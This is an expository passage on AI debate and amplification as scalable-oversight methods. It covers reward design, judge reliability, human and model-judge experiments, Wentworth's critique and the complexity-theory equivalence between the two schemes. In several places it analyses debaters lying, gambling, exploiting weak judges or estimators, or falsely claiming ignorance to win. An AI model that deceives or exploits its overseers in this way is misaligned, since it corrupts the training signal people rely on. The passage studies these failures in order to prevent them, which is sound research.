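Under these rules, Alice can still defend her total of 36 if Bob objects to both of her wrong halves, 16 and 20. She can concede both objections, and the corrected halves, 17 and 19, become part of her argument and still add up to 36. If Bob objects only to the 16, conceding leaves her with 17 and 20, which add up to 37. If she challenges his objection instead, the whole debate depends on the 16, which is wrong.

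Narrowing the dispute to one claim creates a different problem when all the claims are true. Suppose Alice says that entries 1–4 total 17 and entries 5–7 total 11, so the ledger totals 28. Both subtotals are right, but she has left out entry 8. Bob would lose a dispute over either subtotal. *Debate update*, which Barnes and Christiano published later in 2020, adds a question to each round about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. Bob can dispute that question and point out the missing entry. The verdict then covers how the claims fit together as well as the claims themselves.

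### Scoring each turn

Irving and colleagues also considered a version that scores turns separately. It replaces the two debaters with a new pair at every step. Alice₁ and Bob₁ each make a statement, then Alice₂ and Bob₂, and so on. The judge picks a winner from each pair.

This is attractive because a later Alice has no reason to defend an earlier Alice's mistake. In the ordinary game, once Alice has said that entries 5–8 total 23, she needs figures that add up to 23. If a new Alice took over at that point and her reward depended only on her own statement, she could say that the correct figure is 19.

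Someone has to judge moves in the middle of the game, which is difficult. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can tell who won by counting the score but can't say which moves were mistakes, even after watching the whole game. Similarly, Kovařík and Carey (2019) argue in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that the developers of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, couldn't have trained it by having experts approve each move, because some of its moves looked strange or wrong to experts.

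The ledger has the same problem. When Bob disputes the 23, the judge hasn't seen any entries and can't tell whether he chose well. Even at the end, the judge knows only that entry 6 isn't 10. Alice's figure of 14 for entries 5 and 6 could still be right, because the judge hasn't seen entry 5, which might be 8. The result is easier to judge than the moves because the rules make the debate end on a claim small enough to check.

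A more recent design scores every round but asks a person to judge only the last. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover splits the problem into subproblems and proposes answers, and an estimator assigns each answer a probability of being right. The prover then picks a subproblem where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the two debate that subproblem in the next round. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will be inconsistent from one round to the next. In the last round, the reward depends on the gap between the person's ruling and the final estimate. The prover's total reward is the sum over all rounds, and the estimator gets the negative of that total.

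The possible reward grows with every round, so the last round, which a person judges, counts most. The earlier rewards still depend on the opponent's estimates, which may be poor. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on games of this type and found that the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into play that conveyed no information.

### One reward for many turns

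The version with separate pairs becomes ordinary debate if all the Alices share one score and all the Bobs share one score. Sharing scores removes the need to judge individual moves, but training must then work out which moves deserve credit for the result, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose Alice again claims 40, made up of 17 and 23, and Bob correctly disputes the 23. She splits it into 14 and 9. This time Bob disputes the 9, even though that number is correct. She says that the last two entries are 1 and 8. Whichever one he disputes, the judge will find that she told the truth, so Alice wins.

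Bob's first objection was correct and his second was a blunder, but both belong to a lost debate. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model after one debate is proportional to

$$R \,\big(\nabla \log \pi(b_1) + \nabla \log \pi(b_2) + \dots + \nabla \log \pi(b_m)\big)$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are Bob's turns, $\pi(b_i)$ is the probability the model gave to turn $b_i$ at that point in the debate, and $R$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each $\nabla \log \pi(b_i)$ is the change that would make that turn more likely. Because the same $R$ multiplies all of them, the loss makes the good objection less likely along with the bad one. It also makes Alice more likely to claim that the ledger totals 40.

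Over many debates, the errors should partly average out. Bob sometimes wins when he disputes the 23, but if Alice plays well, he never wins when he disputes the 17, so the better objection wins more often. But each debate's result is weak evidence about any one turn, and the longer the debate, the more the other turns affect the result.

Kenton and colleagues use a training method that partly separates the turns. In their three-turn debates, Alice gives a solution, Bob criticises it and Alice replies. Alice's reply receives the same reward as her solution, but for each training problem the system trains on only one of the three turns, which it picks at random. It generates the debate once up to that turn, then samples several versions of the turn and plays each one through to a verdict.

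In the ledger example, this could mean pausing after Alice has said 14 and 9 and sampling four replies from Bob. If three dispute the 14 and win while one disputes the 9 and loses, the difference must come from Bob's reply or what followed it, since the debates were identical until then. The comparison gives a much better idea of which reply was good, and the judge still rules only on complete debates. Early turns remain the hardest to assess because so much can happen after them.

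### Graded payoffs

Rewarding only the win also encourages debaters to gamble. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind may start a large fight, which lowers their expected score but raises their chance of winning. A losing debater might similarly look for a subtle argument that could matter, or try a lie. They suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Debaters would then have no reason to make risky moves that lower their expected score, but the judge would have to provide more information than who won.

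Kenton and colleagues get a graded reward by asking their model judge for eight separate verdicts. If six favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. This reduces the noise from any one verdict, but the reward still measures how consistently the judge sides with Alice, so she receives 1 if the judge makes the same mistake in her favour all eight times.

In a simplified model of debate, Kovařík and Carey tie the payoff to how close each answer is to what the judge ends up believing. If Alice answers $a_1$, Bob answers $a_2$ and the judge's final estimate is $\hat{f}$, Alice receives

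$$u_1 = |\hat{f} - a_2| - |\hat{f} - a_1|$$

and Bob receives $-u_1$. Suppose they are debating how likely a bridge is to need repairs within a year. Alice says 0.9, Bob says 0.6, and the judge ends up at 0.7. Alice receives 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, a narrow loss. An answer of 1.0 would have cost her twice as much. The payoff follows the judge's belief, though, so she gains just as much from moving the judge toward a false answer as toward a true one.

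The grading rule matters most when debaters state probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore propose a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating its real beliefs.

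With a logarithmic score, for instance, the overconfident debater gains $\ln(0.9999/0.98)$, or about 0.02, when the claim is true and loses $\ln(0.02/0.0001)$, or about 5.3, when it is false. The average is a loss of about 0.09 per claim, so exaggerating no longer helps the debater.

None of these payoffs solves the credit problem, because each still gives a debater one number for the whole debate. Barnes and Christiano do penalize one kind of move, taking away a small part of a debater's score when it chooses which claim the next round examines. They introduced the penalty to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question repeatedly.

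### How much of the reasoning counts

In all these versions, the reward is an outcome of the game, even when it adds up results from several rounds. The rules determine how much of the reasoning affects that outcome. If the judge must rule on Alice's total of 36 as soon as she has given her halves, 16 and 20 look as good to the judge as 17 and 19, since both pairs add up to 36. If Bob can force two more splits and the judge rules on the last claim, Alice can lose the debate because of a false figure at any level.

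A false figure can also affect the verdict without the judge checking it. Irving and colleagues built a website where people debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green, Bob could reveal that pixel if she were wrong. When he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right, so her claim affects the verdict.

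A debate verdict can't directly reward or penalize reasoning that the judge doesn't see. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, each debater first thinks in a section that neither its opponent nor the judge can see, then writes its public statement. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to present an argument that differs from the reasoning that led to its answer, because the judge wouldn't accept the shortcuts it used.

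Irving and colleagues suggest bringing some of the private reasoning into the debate by giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal values its network computes. They expect this would make intentional lies trivial for the opponent to discover. The opponent would still have to refute those lies in a way the judge could follow.

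## What people must supply in each scheme

Amplification needs someone who can break a hard question into parts that others can answer, and the training target is only as good as that breakdown. Debate needs a judge who can evaluate arguments they could not have produced, since the quality of the verdict depends on the judge.

| Job | Scheme | Skill it needs | Can a model take it over? | What an error does to training |
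|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose subquestions | Amplification | Seeing which smaller questions would settle a larger one | Yes, by copying people's examples | A missing subquestion spoils the combined answer, and the model copies the bad habit |
| Combine answers | Amplification | Drawing the right conclusion from the subanswers | Yes, in the same way | The model learns a wrong answer, and larger questions build on it |
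| Answer the smallest questions | Amplification | Knowing or looking up a simple fact | Yes, and a database can often do it | Every answer that depends on the fact may be wrong until someone corrects it |
| Compare arguments | Debate | Telling whose case survives the other side's objections | Yes, by learning to predict people's verdicts | The wrong debater gets the reward |
| Check a disputed step | Debate | Verifying one small claim, sometimes in unfamiliar terms | Yes, and in mathematics or code a program may do it | One mistake can reverse the whole result |
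| Set the rules for judging | Debate, and amplification by approval | Foreseeing what a model will do to win | Only in part, because people have to decide what deserves a reward | Every verdict leans the same way, so running more debates doesn't help |

Models can take over most of these jobs by imitating people. In debate, a reward predictor stands in for the human judge, having learned from people's verdicts to predict how they would judge. Irving and colleagues expect it to need less training data than the debaters, since judging should be easier than debating. Developers can test the predictor by having it and a person judge the same debate.

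The last job is harder to hand over. Some questions are too hard to settle in one debate, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits this and can defend the admission. If judges accept that defence too readily, the winning strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. Developers would notice if debaters did this all the time, but they might miss a single case where a debater wrongly claims ignorance on a question that its opponent also failed to answer.

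How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they are scattered or lean one way. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the judge picks the better debater with probability $q$. That debater's expected reward is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

A judge who is right 60% of the time on every question gives the better debater 0.2 per debate on average, a weak signal that still favours right answers. A judge who is right 90% of the time on most questions but only 40% of the time on one topic gives the better debater an average of −0.2 on that topic, so training there favours wrong answers.

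### Passing a problem between strangers

Ought began testing in 2018 whether people could solve problems in small, separate pieces. Ought (2018) describes one project, Relay, as a way to see what strategies people come up with when the software doesn't make them work through questions and subquestions. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which a website could confirm.

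In the relays, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle of this kind. The volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but they were spread unevenly. Fifteen puzzles had five players or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes. Some attempts may therefore have failed as much from lack of time as from the difficulty of sharing the work.

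In the longest relay, 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle, so a lack of total time does not explain why they failed. One line of code handled the first digit of a number wrongly, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes and had to understand both the puzzle and the program to find the bug, which left little time to search for it.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the entire turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Amplification requires people to write subquestions of this kind, which a stranger can answer without knowing the larger problem.

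Goldhaber and Evans don't claim that the relays prove much. The players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone. In a comment, Goldhaber added that the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the results. The relays also lacked the tree structure of amplification, because players inherited a single, growing set of notes.

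### Judging one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had people judge single steps of arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

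Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the steps of the full arguments, the best settings gave 69% accuracy, with 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones accepted. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

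Judges made many errors because they never saw the relevant evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The full review made clear that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but that information was scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. In another case, the subclaims seemed to support the main claim but skipped a step. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because they could answer only with quotations.

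The rule that every step must pass also makes small errors add up. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze a person who checks an AI's claim piece by piece and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Take a conference schedule with 20 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A reviewer who checks one requirement at random has only a 5% chance of finding a single conflict. Checking all 20 should find it. But if the reviewer wrongly flags 2% of sound requirements, a schedule with no conflicts passes with probability

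$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

So the reviewer rejects a third of the good schedules. In a debate, a strong opponent would point out the conflict, and the reviewer would have only one requirement to check.

Splitting can still help if the smaller checks are much easier. Zhang and colleagues model a person's reliability as depending on effort, expertise and the difficulty of each check. In their model, a person with a fixed amount of effort may fail at one large check but succeed at a series of small ones. Whether this holds for a real task depends on how much easier splitting makes each check, which someone would have to measure. Their simulations used models, not people.

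### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the relay results were predictable. In a deliberately one-sided argument, he compares HCH, the tree of people consulting each other, to an infinite bureaucracy. He says most people in real bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because it's hard to coordinate many people and to define their tasks so that the results fit together.

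Wentworth's main examples come from business. A lawyer knows contract law and a business owner knows what the contract is for, but he expects an owner who also knows the law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He likewise expects a product designer who can program to do much better than one who has to explain everything to an engineer. Companies could make a lot of money by closing this gap, and they have had a long time to try.

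Wentworth grants that some work splits well into parts, such as work on production lines. But amplification would need nearly every hard problem to split well, including the many subproblems, and a single one that doesn't could spoil the result.

He also worries that a huge tree would select for compelling messages, whether or not they're true. Someone deep inside it might ignore their question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is compelling, each person passes it up. With enough people in the tree, the messages that reach the top may be the most compelling of an enormous number.

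Those who disagree with Wentworth argue that a company differs from many copies of one model. Employees have conflicting interests, while copies of a model have no careers to protect, and in economic theory such conflicts cause much of the inefficiency of organisations. Wentworth answers that he has worked in startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had many coordination problems.

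Wentworth was more receptive to the reply that copies can share a procedure. Designers could work out an elaborate way of dividing problems once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. He accepted this but said that if the plan depends on such procedures, someone should be testing them on people now. He was less convinced by the argument that the scheme's size might allow strategies no company could use. If every question leads to two more, 100 rounds of training approximate a tree of $2^{100}$ workers, but in his experience organisations get worse as they grow.

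Distillation also weakens the analogy with the relay. After many rounds of training, the helper models may answer in one step a question that used to take a whole tree of subquestions. A person who splits a question then relies on helpers more capable than a stranger with ten minutes.

Before anyone played a relay, one of the critics who replied to Wentworth predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for hard problems, but was more hopeful about 30-minute turns. Both sides expected the relays to go badly, so the result doesn't show which side is right. A better test would give people a shared procedure, time to practise it, and problems that one person couldn't solve in the same total time.

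### Judging without being able to argue

Debate avoids part of this difficulty because the debaters look for the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues point out that debate could work even where no person could find that subquestion. The judge still has to recognise who is right once the debaters have found the point in dispute, and Irving and colleagues discuss several ways this could fail.

The judge may start with a false belief. Suppose the judge thinks supersonic passenger planes never flew, and Alice builds her case on that belief. Bob may rely on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to rate arguments by whether one already agrees with the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge. If people judge some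 questions badly, knowing which ones would also help.

A debate may be too long for a judge to follow all at once. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory, that is enough to judge the debate. In the debate over whether the ledger totals 40, a judge could look at one split at a time, add the two halves, and check that the next split starts from the figure Bob disputed. But they suspect that people would make more mistakes this way. The judges of the film reviews saw only one step, and they missed facts outside it.

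Many weak pieces of evidence are harder to judge than one decisive fact. Suppose Alice lists ten signs that a company will soon fail, each of which would double the odds by itself. Starting from even odds, ten independent signs give odds of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1. If all ten come from the same rumour, the odds are only 2 to 1. Alice has reported every sign correctly, so Bob has to dispute how she combined them, and the judge has to understand why it matters whether they are independent.

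Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, as in the ledger, but the researchers aren't sure it works in general. Debaters could also state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Some evidence can't be divided at all. In one film review, the reviewer implied that the film was good through a whole paragraph of scenes, without stating it in any single sentence.

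The argument may also use concepts the judge has never learned. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference full of terms from category theory. Both accept three statements, but Alice denies that a fourth follows. A judge who understands none of the terms may still see that it does. Alice can't then object to another line instead, because she has already committed to where the first mistake was.

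This depends on the judge being able to apply the concepts mechanically. People often reason with ideas they can't define precisely, and a judge who lacks such an idea has no precise definition to check the argument against. If an argument depends on a new method of reasoning, the debater must first convince the judge that the method is sound.

### Early studies of judges

The first tests hid information from the judge to imitate a gap in ability. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk by Julian Michael, describes several. In 2023, he and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges hadn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. People judged more accurately after debate than after consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong.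 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters in 2024 and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning.

A judge can gain from these debates just by learning what the story says. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. They used weaker models as judges and tested 128 questions on each of nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but when the judge saw everything the debaters saw, it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models judge debates poorly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly.

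### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tests whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend the statements in a pair and told them to keep each turn within 100 words.

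The researchers recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. In the basic condition, each person chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no real change.

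The first gain is more useful than its final level suggests. If a model's reward depended on which statement people picked, the formula above would give the true statement an average reward of −0.17 before the debate and 0.15 after it. Debate would therefore change the reward from favoring the false statement to weakly favoring the true one. However, people in the consultancy condition started close to 50%, so the two groups had different amounts to correct.

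Another condition tested whether people had learned about the topic as a whole. After the debate, they answered a question about a different pair of statements on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the basic condition, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out guessing.

People's more confident judgments were more often correct. In the pooled data from people who read a debate and judged it alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of judgments were correct. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. When the researchers grouped the judgments into votes, simple majorities were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy.

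The researchers then gave the same debates to AI judges. The table compares the results for several models that had not been told to hold any particular belief with the result for people in the basic condition.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
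| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes are the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly and had little room to improve, and even Claude Sonnet 4 finished well above the people.

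To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold one. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The prompt told these judges to keep to a point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were good enough, and these instructions could conflict. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction, which probably doesn't resemble a person's mistaken belief.

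Using more AI judges helped only under some conditions. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't reliably help. When three copies had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but an incorrect one only 18% of the time. Panels of seven that combined several models with assigned personas did better, with accuracy rising from 58% to 64% after discussion. Since the models and personas were changed together, it's unclear which of them helped.

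The questions in this study tested isolated facts and didn't require the judge to follow a long derivation or combine many considerations. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. The gain for people is good evidence that debate can correct a factual misconception, but much weaker evidence that people can judge a debate over a proof or an economic policy.

### A weak judge and a strong critic

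A study from May 2026 by Elasky and colleagues comes closer to the way developers would use debate in training. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. In both versions, the judge can see the whole problem.

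The problems had answers that a program could check, though the judge never saw the result. The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They didn't measure the judge by accuracy alone, because a judge who approves everything looks good when most answers are right. They used macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each is

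$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where, for incorrect answers, $P$ is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified and $R$ is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejected. If 74% of answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 74%. Its $F_1$ is 0.85 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer itself, based on a review of the transcripts.

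| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

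The gain for the larger Qwen pair falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no advantage over a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. If the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge must work out what the program does with that input, rather than just report that the critic disagrees and the proposer stands by the answer. The judges in the last two rows reported the disagreement without checking much more often once a critic had spoken.

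Debate's success depended on whether the critic could check answers better than the judge could. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the models in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so that advantage doesn't explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, and the models that attempted them were among the most capable in the study. Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings.

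Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected barely changed. Approving fewer wrong answers helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

In the three successful pairings, when the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. An independent check helped the judge more than additional argument did. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own answer didn't produce the same gain.

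In the successful pairings, the judges also scored within three points of the critic. A developer could therefore have skipped the judge and got labels of similar quality from the critic. The judge becomes important if training rewards the critic for inventing objections, because someone must then tell real objections from invented ones.

### Replacing people with model judges

These studies told their model judges to judge but didn't train them on people's verdicts, so they don't test the reward predictor that Irving and colleagues proposed. Such a predictor should copy people's mistakes as well as their strengths, and its quality would depend on how many debates people had judged. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that models weren't very good at judging and that debate would probably need a lot of human feedback. The stronger judges of 2026 check arguments more reliably than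 Michael described, but the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges still aren't very good at judging.

Replacing human judges with AI judges can improve verdicts on questions whose answers the model already knows. The AI judges in the October study were mostly more accurate than the human judges before the debate began. But debate is meant for questions that neither people nor the judge can answer alone, and a developer can infer little about those from this advantage. The judge has to learn from the debaters on such questions, so the two conditions from the May study matter more than what the judge already knows.

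Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before using a model judge. A developer would measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, then read a sample of verdicts to see whether the judge checked the critic's claims. The first test needs an answer key, so for economic policy or experimental design, the developer would have to run it on easier questions and hope the result carries over. The second test needs only people who can follow the judge's reasoning.

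People are also needed to find errors that all the model judges share. Ten copies of one model may agree because they all make the same mistake, and ten more verdicts won't reveal it. Human judges also share mistakes, as the 41.3% shows, but possibly different ones. Having both judge a sample of debates would show where they disagree, and those debates are a sensible use of expensive human time. Developers would have to keep sampling during training, because debaters rewarded by a model judge will learn to exploit its mistakes.

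## How one scheme can be turned into the other

Amplification and debate give people different jobs, but both use the same tree of questions. The ledger's tree has 15 questions, from the total of all eight entries down to the single entries. Amplification trains X on all of them, while the debate over Alice's total of 40 covered only four because Bob chose one half to dispute at every split. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Beth Barnes described amplification as imitating all the parts of the tree. In debate, two models represent the tree internally and follow one path down it until they reach something a person can check.

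This makes debate easier to study with people. As Barnes pointed out, acting out a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, because each question should go to someone who doesn't know the wider context. A debate over the same tree takes two debaters and a judge.

### Matching the parts

To compare the schemes, Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules. X is the Answerer, which answers questions. H' is both the Questioner, which splits questions into subquestions, and the Checker, which combines the subanswers.

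| Job | In amplification | In debate | In the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Answerer | Alice | The total is 40 |
| Choose what to examine | Questioner | Bob | What do entries 5–8 add up to? |
| Decide what the replies show | Checker | Judge | 17 and 23 do make 40, but entry 6 isn't 10 |

The match is loosest in the middle row, between Bob and the Questioner. Bob is as strong as Alice, and training rewards him for beating her, but the Questioner only learns to ask what a person would have asked. Debate therefore has two powerful models and a judge, while amplification has one powerful model and two stand-ins for people.

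### Why both reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues base the equivalence on complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The time or memory needed is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$, and exponential if it grows like $2^n$. For $n = 50$, $n^2$ is 2,500 and $2^n$ is about a quadrillion. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

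Suppose two players make 50 moves in total, with two options each time. There are $2^{50}$ possible games, but a program can work out who should win without storing them all. It tries one move, works out who wins from there, erases its work and tries the other. At any moment it stores only the current line of play and a short note for each move in it. This recursion is 50 levels deep and has the same structure as a tree of people who pass subquestions down to others.

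Any computation that needs little memory can also become a debate. With 50 bits of memory, a program has at most $2^{50}$ states, so it must finish within that many steps or repeat itself forever. Alice says what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. Bob says which half of the run is wrong, and Alice then says what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half. After 50 rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

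So PSPACE has two equivalent definitions, one in terms of games of polynomial length and the other in terms of recursion of polynomial depth. Debate matches the game and amplification the recursion. Shorter debates reach smaller classes. If $H(q, \dots)$ means that the judge says yes to question $q$ after reading the statements, the first few levels are:

| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Similar kind of training |
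|---|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P | Copying a person's answers |
| One | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP | Rewarding answers a person can check |
| Two | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | A two-round game |
| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE | A full debate |

The third row reads: Alice has a statement $x$ such that the judge says yes whatever Bob replies.

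The equivalence depends on limiting the depth of the recursion. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Evan Hubinger proved that without that limit, amplification can go beyond PSPACE and solve every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. In his proof, people in the tree ask what one memory cell contains at one step, and they answer by asking a few such questions about the step before. The questions stay short because even step one quadrillion takes only 50 binary digits to write. But the chain of questions may be a quadrillion levels deep, and each round of amplification adds about one level, so no one could train a model that far.

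These proofs also assume a judge or overseer who never errs and a perfectly trained model. In the comments on Hubinger's earlier *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), one reader argued that if no physical machine can solve such hard problems, nobody can build the perfect models whose safety the proofs are about. Another replied that the classes work only as an analogy. The classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a tiny instance of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication counts as easy. Irving and colleagues also call their argument an analogy. It suggests that supervision needn't be what limits the model, but it doesn't estimate what either scheme would achieve with real people.

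It also doesn't show that a model can learn to play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who learn about the judge's standard only from verdicts. They found cases in which opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, but two cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. The cooperating opponent still raises objections, but chooses them to lead the judge to the right conclusion.

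Each wrong verdict can also lead a learner to make many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that take $d$ mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but on which $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. When the learner is shown the correct answers instead of verdicts, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus a term that matters less as $k$ grows. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be easier. But even when two schemes can reach the same answers in theory, a model may learn those answers much more easily under one than the other.

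### Removing the differences

Irving and colleagues say that designers can adjust each difference between the schemes in either direction.

Debate gives feedback on the whole game, while amplification gives feedback on each step. The version of debate in which the judge evaluates a new pair of debaters at every exchange is closer to amplification, and Irving and colleagues knew of no natural way for ordinary debate to imitate it. To make amplification more like debate, a designer can reward every copy of the agent X for the answer to the main question, though the agent did worse when Gandhi and colleagues tried something similar.

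Debate uses reinforcement learning, while the simplest form of amplification uses imitation. Most of this difference disappears if amplification instead trains its model on an overseer's approval. The model could offer two answers, and the overseer could ask copies of the model some subquestions before choosing the better one, which looks a lot like a debate. Debate becomes more like amplification if the debaters also train on statements that people wrote. This adds some process-based feedback, because the model then learns to argue as a person would as well as to win.

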